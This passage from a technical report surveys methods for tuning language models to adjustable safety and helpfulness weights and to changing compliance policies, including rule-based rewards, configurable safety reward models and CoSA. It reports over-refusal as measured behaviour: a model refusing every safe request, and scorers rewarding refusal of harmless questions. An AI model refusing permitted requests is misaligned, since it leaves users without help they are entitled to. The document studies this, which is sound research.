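| 0.3 | 1.24; 5.54 | 1.41; 4.37 | 0.99; 2.10 | 2.42; 5.82 |
| 0.5 | 3.46; 7.94 | 3.51; 8.09 | 2.42; 5.82 | 4.47; 9.86 |
| 0.7 | 3.54; 10.58 | 5.09; 10.86 | 4.47; 9.86 | 5.80; 11.76 |
| 0.9 | 4.75; 11.97 | 6.81; 12.42 | 5.80; 11.76 | 8.48; 13.20 |

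Excluding the weight of 0.5, merged models differed from directly trained ones by an average of 1.11 points on helpfulness and 1.18 on cost. For nearest-model selection, the differences were 1.06 and 2.32. Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that neither method reliably matches direct training.

This is a fair description of the gaps, but a gap doesn't mean the reused model is worse. At weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, one of the neighbouring models was both more helpful and safer than the directly trained model. At 0.3, the merged model was better on both measures. Each weight had only one training run, so much of the gap may be due to chance differences between runs.

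The test also put nearest-model selection at a disadvantage. Every target lay halfway between two trained weights, and the researchers broke ties by taking the lower one. For a target of 0.1, the rule therefore picked the model tuned only for harmlessness. Its cost differed from the direct model's by 4.90 points, compared with only 0.43 points for the model at 0.2.

For the publisher, the more useful finding is that cost changes unevenly as the weight on helpfulness rises. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.2 moved cost by 29% of its whole range. The cost model's threshold between safe and unsafe is zero, and only the model at weight 0 and the merged model at 0.1 had an average cost below it. Nobody could have predicted this from the weights, so a developer has to measure each setting before offering it to users.

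### Averaging models tuned for single controls

Rewarded Soups, a 2023 method that later papers often use as a baseline, fine-tunes one model per control, all from the same starting point, then averages their parameters in the proportions the user wants. Four training runs would cover all 286 of the publisher's settings.

One reason to expect this to work is that, when tuning changes the parameters only slightly, the change in a response's log-probability is roughly proportional to the change in parameters. Averaging two models' parameters therefore roughly averages their log-probabilities, and averaging log-probabilities gives the target for the weighted sum, as shown in the earlier section on steering. The approximation gets worse as the models move further from their starting point.

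Even if averaging were exact, it would dilute each control. In the 10/40/40/10 table, a model tuned for one control alone needs a multiplier of 4 for 80% of its stories to pass that control. An equal average of the two tuned models has a multiplier of 2 for each control, so 57% of its stories pass each control and 19% pass both. Raising the pass rate to 80% for each control at once takes multipliers of 12.3. No average of the two models can reach these, because that would mean adding about 1.8 times each model's full change in parameters, rather than the half that an equal average adds.

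Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, studied how smoothly such averages behave. They tuned two versions of Llama 2 7B for each of five attributes, one at each extreme, such as formal and informal. A setting αᵢ between 0 and 1 chooses a point between the two extremes of attribute i, and a share λᵢ determines how much that attribute contributes to the final model:

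parameters = original + sum over attributes of λᵢ × [αᵢ × (change for the high extreme) + (1 − αᵢ) × (change for the low extreme)]

The shares add up to 1. The models continued 1,000 story prompts, and a classifier for each attribute scored the results. When only one attribute was used, its score rose smoothly as α went from 0 to 1. α could go to about −1 or 2 before the text deteriorated and the scores became erratic. With all five attributes in the mix, changing one attribute's α mainly changed that attribute's score, although the effect was weaker when the attribute had a smaller share.

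Some combinations behaved worse. In mixtures of humour, formality and simplicity, the averaged models were the most neutral in both humour and formality, when they should have fallen between the extremes. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis attribute this to correlations between the attributes, since a model tuned for one can already score high or low on another. Most of the other combinations they tried showed little of this. Controls such as safety and rater preference may interact more than these styles do.

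A variant called Bone Soups tunes each starting model for an uneven mixture of controls rather than for a single control. In tests by Lee and colleagues, Bone Soups improved on Rewarded Soups, but its range of trade-offs collapsed for some mixtures, including one its developers had recommended.

### One model that reads the weights

Lee and colleagues put a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" in front of the user's request. Their method, MAESTRO, tunes the model with reinforcement learning and rewards each answer by a weighted sum, using the weights in that sentence. When asked which animals a person can hunt for fun, the tuned model lists deer, ducks and other game if all the weight is on helpfulness. With equal weights it adds advice about local laws and licences, and with all the weight on harmlessness it declines to answer.

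Earlier methods put reward scores rather than weights in the prompt. Rewards-in-Context fine-tunes a model to imitate existing answers, each labelled with the reward scores it received. A developer must then convert the desired weights into target scores, which requires knowing each reward model's range of scores. The method may also depend too heavily on particular reward models. When Lee and colleagues rescored every method's answers with reward models that none of the methods had trained on, Rewards-in-Context's scores fell sharply, while MAESTRO stayed ahead.

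*Controllable Preference Optimization* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses tags that request a level for a control, such as helpfulness 5. The model first learns to imitate answers labelled with their levels. It then trains with a version of DPO in which the requested level determines which response counts as better. A response loses points the further it is from a requested level. For controls with no requested level, a higher score is better.

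Suppose one response scores 4 for helpfulness and 2 for honesty, and another scores 3 and 5. With both controls weighted equally, each response's total is its helpfulness score minus the gap between its honesty score and the one requested by the prompt's tag. If the tag requests honesty 5, the totals are 1 and 3, so the second response wins. If it requests honesty 2, the totals are 4 and 0, so the first wins. The model learns from pairs like this that its response should depend on the tag.

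The researchers tuned Mistral-7B this way and had GPT-4 score its answers from 1 to 10. They used a separate set of test prompts for each control, and the harmlessness prompts were attempts to trick the model.

| Method and setting | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Curry-DPO, a variant of DPO | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 | 6.71 |
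| Tag for helpfulness 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| Tag for honesty 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| Tag for harmlessness 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |

Guo and colleagues report an average of 7.69 for their method, but this takes the best score for each control from a different row. No single setting beats Curry-DPO's average. To get 7.69 in practice, the publisher would have to recognise a trick question before choosing the tag, and people who write trick questions try to make that difficult. Changing the tag clearly affects the model's behaviour, since harmlessness more than doubles between the first tag and the last, but the results don't show that the model can satisfy all three controls at once.

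Multi-Objective Control, which He and colleagues describe in *One Model for All*, returns to weights and reinforcement learning. It maximises the weighted sum of rewards, with a penalty if the average rewards are too far from the weights. For weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the penalty is zero when the average rewards are close to 0.8 and 0.2. Outside that range, it discourages rewards that are too high as well as too low. At each step, the method chooses how much the penalty counts, looking for a direction that improves both parts of the objective. The researchers used an approximation that avoids computing separate gradients, which allowed them to tune a 7-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card.

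The penalty uses a weight as if it were a reward level, so the method, unlike ordinary tuning, depends on where each reward model's zero lies. Comparisons alone don't determine that zero point.

### Measuring a whole range of trade-offs

Researchers often use *hypervolume* to compare methods that produce many trade-offs. With two controls, each balance between them gives a point whose coordinates are the average scores. The researcher chooses a reference point worse than all of these points and draws a rectangle between it and each one, with the two points at opposite corners. The hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. With three controls, it is a volume.

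If the reference point is (0, 0) and two settings score (3, 1) and (1, 3), each rectangle has an area of 3 and they overlap in an area of 1, so the hypervolume is 5. A third setting at (2, 2) raises it to 6. But a model that can't be adjusted and scores (2.5, 2.5) has a hypervolume of 6.25. Hypervolume therefore mixes the quality of the answers with the range of choice. It also depends on the reference point and the scale of the rewards, so values from different papers aren't comparable.

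He and colleagues report the following hypervolumes.

| Method | Humour and helpfulness | Harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Objective Control | 14.18 | 10.22 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.69 | 9.26 |
| Separate model for each weight | 6.77 | 9.05 |
| Rewarded Soups | 6.10 | 8.91 |

The single model's large lead over the separate models is surprising, because a model trained for one set of weights has only one balance to learn. Part of the explanation is that the researchers trained separate models for only five sets of weights but tested the other methods on 11, and extra points can raise the hypervolume but never lower it. The separate runs may also have stopped short of their best result, or the single model may have drifted further from the reference model. The comparison shows that one model can cover a wide range of balances, but it is weak evidence that putting the weights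 in the prompt works better than training a separate model for each set.

He and colleagues also checked whether the balance of rewards followed the weights. They ranked the settings by the balance each produced and compared this ranking with the order of the weights. The two orders matched perfectly for both Multi-Objective Control and the separate models, and almost perfectly for Rewarded Soups. Rewards-in-Context had rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.91.

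Training used only 11 sets of weights. On four random collections of new weights, the model showed no obvious loss of quality and beat Rewards-in-Context in most cases. Training had included both extremes, so every new setting lay between two used in training. This is a good result for a publisher who wants to adjust the balance gradually, but it covers only new proportions of two controls already used in training.

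### Preparing for the worst choice of weights

A model that takes the weight on each control as input must be trained on a variety of weights, and their distribution affects the range of balances it learns. When Lee and colleagues drew the training weights mostly from near the middle, their model learned a good range for harmlessness and helpfulness. The range collapsed for humour and helpfulness, but drawing weights near the extremes restored it.

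Training for the average can also produce a model that does poorly on weightings that rarely come up. Suppose 10% of the possible weightings are difficult. One model has a weighted score of 2.5 on the easy weightings and 0.5 on the difficult ones, and another scores 2 and 1. Their averages are 2.3 and 1.9, so ordinary training would result in the first model, although it works much worse for users who choose the difficult weightings.

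MAESTRO instead maximises the average score under the worst mix of weightings that an adversary can choose:

maximise over models the minimum over mixes of [average of w₁r₁ + … + wₖrₖ]

The adversary is a short calculation that adjusts a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of proportions, with one parameter per control. If all the parameters are 1, every weighting is equally likely. Raising them all equally concentrates the weightings around equal shares, and raising one favours that control. Before each training step, the model answers eight prompts with weightings from the current distribution. The adversary then makes low-scoring weightings more likely, and the model trains on 64 prompts with weightings from the new distribution. For the adversary's update, the method converts each reward to roughly its rank among the eight answers, so that a reward model with larger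 numbers doesn't dominate.

The researchers used MAESTRO to tune Llama 2 7B with five random seeds. On BeaverTails, its lowest weighted score at any setting was 0.76 for harmlessness and helpfulness, compared with 0.41 for the best of four other methods. For humour and helpfulness, its lowest score was 1.08, compared with 0.67. On summaries, where the two controls barely conflict, Bone Soups did better, with a lowest score of −0.18 compared with −0.28 for MAESTRO. Training with MAESTRO took about 9 GPU-hours, compared with 102 for eleven separate models.

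However, a low score doesn't always mean a weighting needs more training. If the model scores 0.9 at a weighting where the best possible score is 1.0, and 1.5 at another where it could reach 3, the adversary favours the first, although the second has far more room for improvement. Measuring the shortfall from the best possible score would avoid this, but estimating that score for every weighting requires the separate training runs that the method is meant to replace.

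Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding steers the model's writing using the least favourable weights on the controls, so users don't have to state a preference. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the method leaves the main model unchanged, learns a predictor for each control's final score, and recalculates the weights at every step. For any one continuation, the least favourable weights all go to the control with the lowest predicted score. A continuation with predictions of 0.5 and 0.5 therefore beats one with 0.9 and 0.2, although an equally weighted sum would favour the second. Comparing the lowest scores makes sense only if the controls are scored on the same scale.

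Both methods protect the publisher from guessing wrongly about the balance users will want, but not from correlations between the controls. In the earlier example, the average score on each control is 0.5 after "Midnight" and 0.3 after "Grandma", so "Midnight" scores higher at every weighting, including the worst, even though no story that starts with it passes both controls.

They also don't protect against a faulty scorer. MAESTRO's training on HH-RLHF used the harmlessness scorer that rewarded refusing a question about yogurt. Even at the worst weighting, a good score is an average over answers, so it doesn't rule out a rare story that sends a child into an old refrigerator.

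### What no setting of the dial can change

All of these methods aim at some version of the target for a weighted sum of scores. The user can change the weights but not the scores, so if two stories have the same score on every control, the ratio of their probabilities is the same at every setting. Suppose the publisher introduces a rule that stories mustn't reveal which school a child attends. If two stories score equally on safety, toxicity, suitability and rater preference, but one names the school, no combination of the four weights can make that story less likely relative to the other. The publisher has to add a score that differs between them.

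Redefining an existing control causes a similar problem. Suppose the publisher decides to allow stories about a grandparent's death. The old suitability scorer marks these stories down, so the publisher could try turning down the weight on suitability. But if the scorer gives such a story the same low score as a gory one, turning down the weight makes both more likely by the same factor, when the publisher wanted only the story about the grandparent.

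Changing a setting is enough when the existing scores already measure what needs to change. If a network scores suitability by predicting a recommended age, the publisher can lower the requested age from ten to six without redefining anything, provided that the network is accurate for six-year-olds and the model can write stories for them. A scorer trained only on comparisons of stories for ten-year-olds has no age setting to change.

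In one result from Lee and colleagues, tuning on one pair of controls seems to carry over to another. They took a model tuned for harmlessness and helpfulness, changed the sentence in the prompt to ask for humour and helpfulness, and described humour in a line of instructions. Without more training, the model covered most of the range of a model tuned for that pair. The original model, with the same prompts, covered only a quarter to a fifth as much. They conclude that training had taught the model to act on stated proportions in general.

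That may be true, but the test was easy. Both pairs included helpfulness, and the humour scorer gives higher scores to brief, casual replies, while the helpfulness scorer gives higher scores to long ones. A model that has learned to vary its helpfulness could therefore cover part of the new range by changing the length of its answers. A new rule about naming schools would be a harder test, because it isn't correlated with any of the old controls.

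## What has to be retrained when the compliance policy changes?

The rule about naming schools is invented, but developers do change their rules. On 18 December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. According to *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), ChatGPT should put teenagers' safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals, and take extra care with things such as self-harm, romantic roleplay, dangerous activities and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

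OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list more changes from the same period. In October 2025, OpenAI extended the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania. In August 2026, it clarified how its models may relate to teenagers and removed guidance written for older models. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* reports that the chatbot now shouldn't call itself a friend or suggest to a teenager that it has feelings. An unchanged model that met every rule in September 2025 could therefore have broken several rules a year later.

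### Four kinds of change

Suppose the publisher raises the required share of suitable stories from 80% to 90%. The scorers are still valid because the definition of a suitable story is the same, but all the weights change, including those on controls whose requirements stay the same. In the 10/40/40/10 table, reaching 80% on both controls takes a multiplier of 12.3 for each. Raising only the suitability requirement to 90% takes a multiplier of 28.6 for suitability and 14.2 for rater preference. The rater preference multiplier also rises because most suitable stories in that table are unpopular.

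A policy change can also shift the priority given to each control, as when OpenAI decided to put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals. The scorers again remain valid, but the weights given to their scores change.

Redefining a rule makes some of the old labels wrong. Suppose the publisher's edition for teenagers allows romantic plots from age 13, and the publisher raises the limit to 16. A love story for a 14-year-old used to pass and now fails. Raising the threshold to 16 on a scorer that predicts a recommended age would also exclude every other story recommended for 13 to 15, so the publisher has to relabel the love stories. If its labels are comparisons, it can't tell which ones depended on romance, so it has to recheck every pair that includes a love story. If 5% of stories contain romance, that is nearly 10% of pairs.

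Finally, the publisher can add or drop a rule. A new rule has no labels. Dropping a rule is easy if it has its own scorer, since the publisher can set that scorer's weight to zero. Dropping a rule is much harder if one scorer learned from overall judgements that combined several rules.

OpenAI's rules for teenagers add a further complication because they apply only to some users. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users enter the teenage version automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. The adult rules still apply to everyone else. A developer who wants one model to serve both groups therefore has to train it on the same requests under both sets of rules, with some indication of the user's age.

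### What each design has to redo

In the table below, a rule changes when the developer redefines, adds or drops it. "Every change" also includes changes to required pass rates and the balance between controls.

| Design | Relabelling | New reward model or predictor | New weights | New tuning of the main model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed rewards | When a rule changes | When a rule changes | Every change, by trial and error | Every change |
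| Sequential tuning with DPO | When a rule changes | Never | Every change, as the strength of a stage | Every change, sometimes from an earlier model |
| Partial-text predictors | When a rule changes | When a rule changes | Every change | Never |
| Constraint weights | When a rule changes | When a rule changes | Every change, by calculation | Every change |
| Rewards computed from written rules | Only a small test set | Never, but the rule's text changes | Every change, in minutes | Every change |

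However, a model that takes each control's weight from its prompt can be switched to a new balance without more tuning. Rejection sampling never requires changing the main model, although a stricter rule means discarding more stories.

Partial-text predictors seem to take the least work to update, because the publisher only has to relabel finished stories, give every fragment its story's new label, and train one new predictor. But separate predictors still don't capture the correlations between controls, and a single joint predictor has to be retrained whenever any rule changes.

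Constrained methods keep the required levels separate from the scorers. For example, in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) learn a cost function for each constraint from good and bad examples and store the limits separately, so a developer can change a limit without relearning the cost function. Their evidence comes mainly from a text-based navigation game with moving danger zones, so it is of little use for judging how the method would handle a chatbot's compliance policies. With one-shot dualisation, even when a rule is redefined, the developer only has to rescore the existing sample of responses on that control.

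Sequential tuning has trouble with relaxed rules. As the section on forgetting showed, ideal tuning in stages adds the scores together, so the old rule's score still counts after the publisher tunes for the new rule. Suppose the first stage made stories about a grandparent's death nine times rarer relative to other stories, and the new rule gives them the same score as other stories. Tuning for the new rule then leaves them nine times rarer. To fix this, the publisher has to go back to a model saved before the old stage or reward these stories enough to cancel the factor of nine. Forgetting might undo some of the old rule, but the publisher wouldn't control how much. Tightening a rule is easier, because another stage can lower the probability of whatever the publisher has newly banned.

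### How graded statements become a reward

Written rules can replace most of the relabelling and reward model retraining, both of which are slow. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's version. The team had seen labelling errors that were expensive to fix. For example, some annotators ranking answers to requests about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users elsewhere.

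Their example compliance policy sorts requests into categories in four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. For each category, it specifies whether the model should refuse briefly, refuse with sympathy or comply. The researchers broke these instructions into *propositions*, yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology or criticises the user. A language model grades each proposition using the request and the answer, and the score is its probability of replying "yes".

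The propositions also combine into five classes, from an ideal answer to one with forbidden content. An ideal refusal apologises, declines and doesn't judge the user. If the grader gives probabilities of 0.9 for an apology, 0.95 for a refusal and 0.1 for judgemental language, the product for the ideal class is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.77. The researchers then rescale the five products to add up to 1. The total reward for an answer is

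helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + … + wₙφₙ

where the φs are the probabilities of the propositions and classes. There are 18 to 23 of them, depending on the type of response. The helpfulness score comes from an ordinary reward model that has seen no unsafe requests.

To fit the weights, the researchers had a language model write four answers to each request. For a request that the model should refuse, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. The written rules determine their order, so nobody has to rank them. Each pair contributes a loss of

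max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better one)

which is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. Suppose the helpfulness scores are 3 for the forbidden answer and 1 for the perfect refusal, and their probabilities of being ideal are 0.1 and 0.9. If this were the only feature, its weight would have to be at least 3.75, because 0.8 × 3.75 = 3 makes up the deficit of 2 and adds the lead of 1. The fit therefore adjusts the rules to the reward model's scale, which a developer who sums separately trained rewards has to do by guesswork. It takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 requests per category were enough.

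When a rule changes, the developer rewrites the grader's instructions, generates new examples and refits the weights. People still have to check the grader, and Mu and colleagues labelled 518 answers to do so. The main model then needs another round of reinforcement learning.

The researchers compared three versions of a model similar in size to GPT-4. People who knew the rules well judged the answers.

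| Training | No unsafe content | No needless refusal | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so it counts an unsafe answer and a needless refusal as equally bad. By this measure, the model trained with rule-based rewards did better than the one trained on human safety labels, which did worse than a model trained with no safety data. A children's publisher would probably give more weight to unsafe answers, and the human-label model produced fewer of them. On 790 risky requests from real conversations, an automatic check found unsafe content in 0.2% of its answers, compared with 4.0% of the rule-based model's.

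The human-label model also had to be fixed before the comparison. Its first version refused every safe request in the test. Only a third of the safe requests in its training data came with a refusal that annotators had ranked low, so the reward model hadn't learned that such refusals were bad. The researchers discovered this only after reinforcement learning finished. A written rule lowers the reward for a needless refusal as soon as the model produces one.

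One experiment resembles a real rule change. Mu and colleagues added the rule-based rewards to a reward model trained on outdated safety data, which had led to many needless refusals. The tuned model became safer, and needless refusals fell by about 10 percentage points. Written rules can therefore partly correct an old reward model without retraining it. But the experiment dealt with a whole body of outdated data, so we can't tell how precisely the method would carry out a change to one rule.

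The method depends on a capable grader. The largest model judged the propositions correctly 93.6% of the time, and the next size down only 74.8%. The method also needs rules that break into simple statements. "The story names the reader's school" is easy to grade, but "the story is too frightening for a ten-year-old" is almost as hard to grade as the original judgement. Since the total reward is still a sum, a very high helpfulness score can outweigh a broken rule.

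### A reward model that reads the rules

Some classifiers can take a set of rules as part of their input. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers rules for teenagers written as prompts for an open safety classifier, so that developers can edit them to suit their product. But according to *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, such classifiers make poor rewards. Their probabilities tend to be either close to 0 or 1 or nearly the same for every answer, which leaves little signal for reinforcement learning.

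The paper's alternative is the Configurable Safety Reward Model (CSRM), built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It takes a conversation, the latest response and a list of rules as input, and returns a graded safety score.

If the rules never changed during training, the model could ignore them and memorise which responses are unsafe. The researchers therefore kept real conversations and altered the rules. For each response, another language model proposed one new rule that the response would break and one that it wouldn't. The researchers randomly removed some of the original rules and sometimes inserted the new ones. A response counts as unsafe if it breaks any rule still on the list. For example, a story with a betting tip might be safe under rules about violence but unsafe once a rule against gambling is added. The rule changes determine the new labels, so people don't have to label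 the responses again.

The researchers also wrote stricter and more lenient versions of each rule. The lenient versions ban only the most severe kinds of violation, and the stricter ones also ban less severe kinds. Training teaches CSRM to score the same response as safer under the lenient version. Language models don't always write such rules as intended, so the researchers kept a pair of versions only if a classifier using the strict one flagged nearly everything it flagged with the lenient one. When they checked 100 of the remaining pairs by hand, 85% had the intended order.

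CoSApien and DynaBench, two benchmarks with rules CSRM hadn't seen, tested whether this worked. F1 here combines the share of flagged responses that were unsafe with the share of unsafe responses that were flagged, so it isn't comparable with the F1 for OpenAI's method.

| Scorer | CoSApien F1 | DynaBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 84.0% | 13.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 86.9% | 38.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the rules in its prompt | 81.4% | 73.4% |
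| CSRM trained without new or removed rules | 81.5% | 69.2% |
| CSRM | 94.6% | 75.8% |

The altered rules account for most of the gain. Without them, CSRM did worse on DynaBench than the Llama model it started from. With them, it beat that model by a wide margin on CoSApien but by only 2.4 points on DynaBench, whose rules are designed to be logically harder. CoSApien has only 200 prompts.

CSRM flagged 84.3% of a set of responses that each broke a single rule. With that rule deleted from the list, it still flagged about 72%. Replacing the rule with one that explicitly allowed the content reduced this to about 14%. CSRM evidently applies some general standard of what is unsafe when no rule covers the content. A publisher who wants to permit stories about a grandparent's death should therefore replace the ban with a rule that explicitly allows them, because deleting the ban may have very little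 effect.

The researchers then used CSRM to tune a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for five settings, including a film producer and a language-learning service. The reward was the safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, so an answer with a safety score near zero received almost no reward, however helpful it was. They compared an offline method based on DPO with a reinforcement-learning method, REINFORCE++. The table gives averages over the five settings.

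| Safety reward | Tuning method | Safety | Helpfulness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | Offline | 0.70 | 4.83 | 3.31 |
| Prompted Llama 3.1 8B | Offline | 0.87 | 4.12 | 3.51 |
| CSRM | Offline | 0.88 | 4.30 | 3.67 |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | REINFORCE++ | 0.73 | 4.44 | 3.25 |
| Prompted Llama 3.1 8B | REINFORCE++ | 0.90 | 3.61 | 3.28 |
| CSRM | REINFORCE++ | 0.81 | 4.80 | 3.87 |

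CSRM had the highest combined score in every setting with both methods. With REINFORCE++, however, its lead came from helpfulness, and its safety was lower than the prompted Llama reward's in all five settings. The researchers attribute this difference to the model tuned with the Llama reward being too cautious. They may be right, but a publisher with a strict safety requirement would choose CSRM with offline tuning, even though its combined score is lower than with REINFORCE++. The researchers didn't look specifically for answers that follow a rule's wording but defeat its purpose.

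With CSRM, the publisher doesn't have to relabel data or train a new reward model, but it still has to repeat the tuning, since each of the five settings needed its own run on 1,024 prompts.

### Tuning directly from the policy text

*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang et al., 2026) uses no reward model. It builds on the observation that a model often follows rules better when their text is in its prompt, and trains the model to behave the same way without that text.

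A strong language model first reads the compliance policy and writes requests that would lead to violations. Many of these are not useful for training because the model being retrained already handles them well. To find the useful ones, the researchers generate two answers to each request, one with the policy text in the prompt and one without. They then calculate how likely the model would be to write each answer without the text, and rank the requests by the difference. If the average log-probability per token is −0.5 for the model's usual answer and −2.0 for the answer written with the text, the difference of 1.5 shows that the text changes the model's behaviour a lot, so the request is worth keeping. A request with a difference of 0.1 would rank near the bottom.

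During training, the model answers the selected requests without seeing the text. A teacher, which is a copy of the model that does see the text, computes next-token probabilities at each token of the answer, and training reduces the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the model's. The teacher's parameters are a slowly updated average of the trained model's. Training takes about 10 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model.

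The general policy is based on guidance from NIST, the US standards institute. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first column is the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over four tests, so lower is better.

| Method | Successful attacks | Safe requests answered | Maths problems correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.5% | 94.4% | 53.4% |
| Policy text in the prompt | 19.3% | 85.2% | 54.2% |
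| Imitating safe answers | 8.0% | 81.6% | 40.4% |
| GRPO with a reward model that reads the text | 7.5% | 82.0% | 52.4% |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% | 54.2% |

PolicyAlign's lead in safety over the other two training methods is small. Its clearer advantage is that the trained model refused fewer safe requests, and it kept the maths ability that imitation damaged. The trained model was also much safer than the original model with the policy text in its prompt, which is possible because the teacher improves along with the model it teaches. Choosing the requests also helped, as the model resisted 87.6% of attacks on one test, compared with 74.1% when the same number of requests were chosen at random.

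The method also worked with professional codes for medicine, law and finance. On one finance test, it reduced the average harmfulness of answers to unsafe requests from 4.29 to 2.21 on a scale from 1 to 5, which still leaves room for improvement. The model answered 99.3% of safe requests, compared with 85.6% when it was trained to imitate safe answers.

These experiments don't show whether a model still follows older rules after it is trained on new ones. Wu and colleagues point out that training only on new data risks forgetting and that full retraining is expensive. But each run started from the original model and taught it one policy. They tested whether the model lost knowledge or reasoning ability, but not whether training on a second policy reduced compliance with the first. They leave policy versions, conflicting rules and repeated updates to future work. Because the method needs no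 labels, a developer could put the old and new rules in one text and generate requests for both, which might preserve compliance with the old rules at little cost.

Relaxing a rule would require changing the method, which generates requests that break the policy and so would generate none for a dropped rule. The publisher would have to add its own requests for stories about a grandparent's death and check that the teacher writes those stories when the policy text allows them, since the teacher may still have the old rule in its parameters.

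## Can a model follow a compliance policy that it reads at run time?

Most of the designs in the previous section must be tuned again for each new rule. A developer could instead tune a model once to follow written rules in general, then supply the current compliance policy as text at run time. The answering model can read the policy before it writes, or a separate filter can use it to check the finished answer.

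### Rules in the answering model's prompt

Developers already steer models with a system prompt, text that comes before the user's request. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, found that this works poorly when the text changes what counts as safe. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a *safety configuration*, a plain-language description of what an organisation allows and forbids. A configuration for a public prosecutor allowed discussion of bias in how offenders choose victims, but the model refused to suggest why a set of victims were all male students of colour. A version of Llama without the usual safety tuning wrote a story about a bar that served cold beer, even though its configuration, for a book publisher in Arab and Islamic regions, banned alcohol. Adding example answers to the prompt helped a little, but the benefit levelled off at around 15 examples.

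Their framework, Controllable Safety Alignment (CoSA), trains the model to obey whichever configuration it receives, so changing a rule means editing its text. An authorised person in the organisation submits a configuration, and the model's provider reviews it before putting it in the system prompt. End users can't write configurations, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a user might still try to override one by how they word a request.

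For training to work, the better answer has to depend on the configuration. The researchers sorted the risks in about 40,000 prompts into eight categories, such as violence and privacy violation. Each configuration allows some categories and forbids the rest, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and ten templates turn these into 2,560 differently worded texts. The researchers paired every prompt with four kinds of configuration. The first allowed no risks, the second allowed only some of the risks in the prompt, and the third allowed all of them. The fourth allowed a risk that wasn't in the prompt but forbade one that was.

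GPT-4o and a copy of it with the safety training removed then wrote answers, and language-model judges listed the risks in each one. An answer's error is

error = α × (number of allowed risks) + β × (number of forbidden risks) + γ if it doesn't address the request

where α is small, γ is medium and β is large. The preferred answer in a pair must contain no forbidden risk, and the rejected answer must have a larger error.

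Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 1 and β is 3, and the request is for a sword fight. A violent scene has an error of 0.1 if the configuration allows violence and 3 if it forbids it, while a refusal has an error of 1 either way. The violent scene is therefore better than the refusal only when the configuration allows violence. A comic duel in which nobody gets hurt has an error of 0 under both configurations, so the model also learns not to add violence that the request doesn't need. This procedure produced 122,000 pairs. The model first learned to imitate the preferred answers and then trained on the pairs with DPO.

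### Results on new configurations

The *CoSA-Score* multiplies each answer's helpfulness, from 0 to 1, by +1 if the answer obeys the configuration and by −1 if it doesn't, then averages the results. A refusal has no helpfulness, so it scores 0.

The researchers tested the method on 3,200 prompts under eight configurations. Three of the configurations involved weapons, drugs or sexual content, which they had left out of training. GPT-4o judged the answers.

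| Model | Familiar configurations: helpful and safe | Helpful but unsafe | New configurations: helpful and safe | Helpful but unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, configuration in the prompt | 23.7% | 2.0% | 14.7% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o, configuration in the prompt | 32.8% | 0.8% | 28.7% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after CoSA training | 52.0% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 8.0% |

Training more than doubled Llama's share of helpful and safe answers, even on new configurations, but it also more than doubled the share of unsafe answers. The CoSA-Score still rose because a safe answer offsets an equally helpful unsafe one. It went from 0.182 to 0.408 on familiar configurations and from 0.091 to 0.293 on new ones.

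A children's publisher would reject that trade-off. Based on the percentages in the table, the trained Llama is better than the original on familiar configurations only if the harm from one unsafe answer is less than the benefit from about nine good ones. On new configurations, the break-even point is between five and six good answers.

The new configurations also resembled the training ones, since both came from lists of allowed categories. CoSApien is a more realistic test. Red-teaming specialists, who look for ways to make models misbehave, wrote five detailed configurations with 40 prompts each. One, for a game developer, allows blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. A human annotator found that 77.0% of the trained model's answers were helpful and safe and 8.0% were helpful but unsafe. For the Llama version without the usual safety tuning, given five examples, the figures were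 64.5% and 23.5%. The trained model did worst on requests it should fulfil only in part, but only 21 of the 200 prompts were of this kind.

### Filters that read the rules

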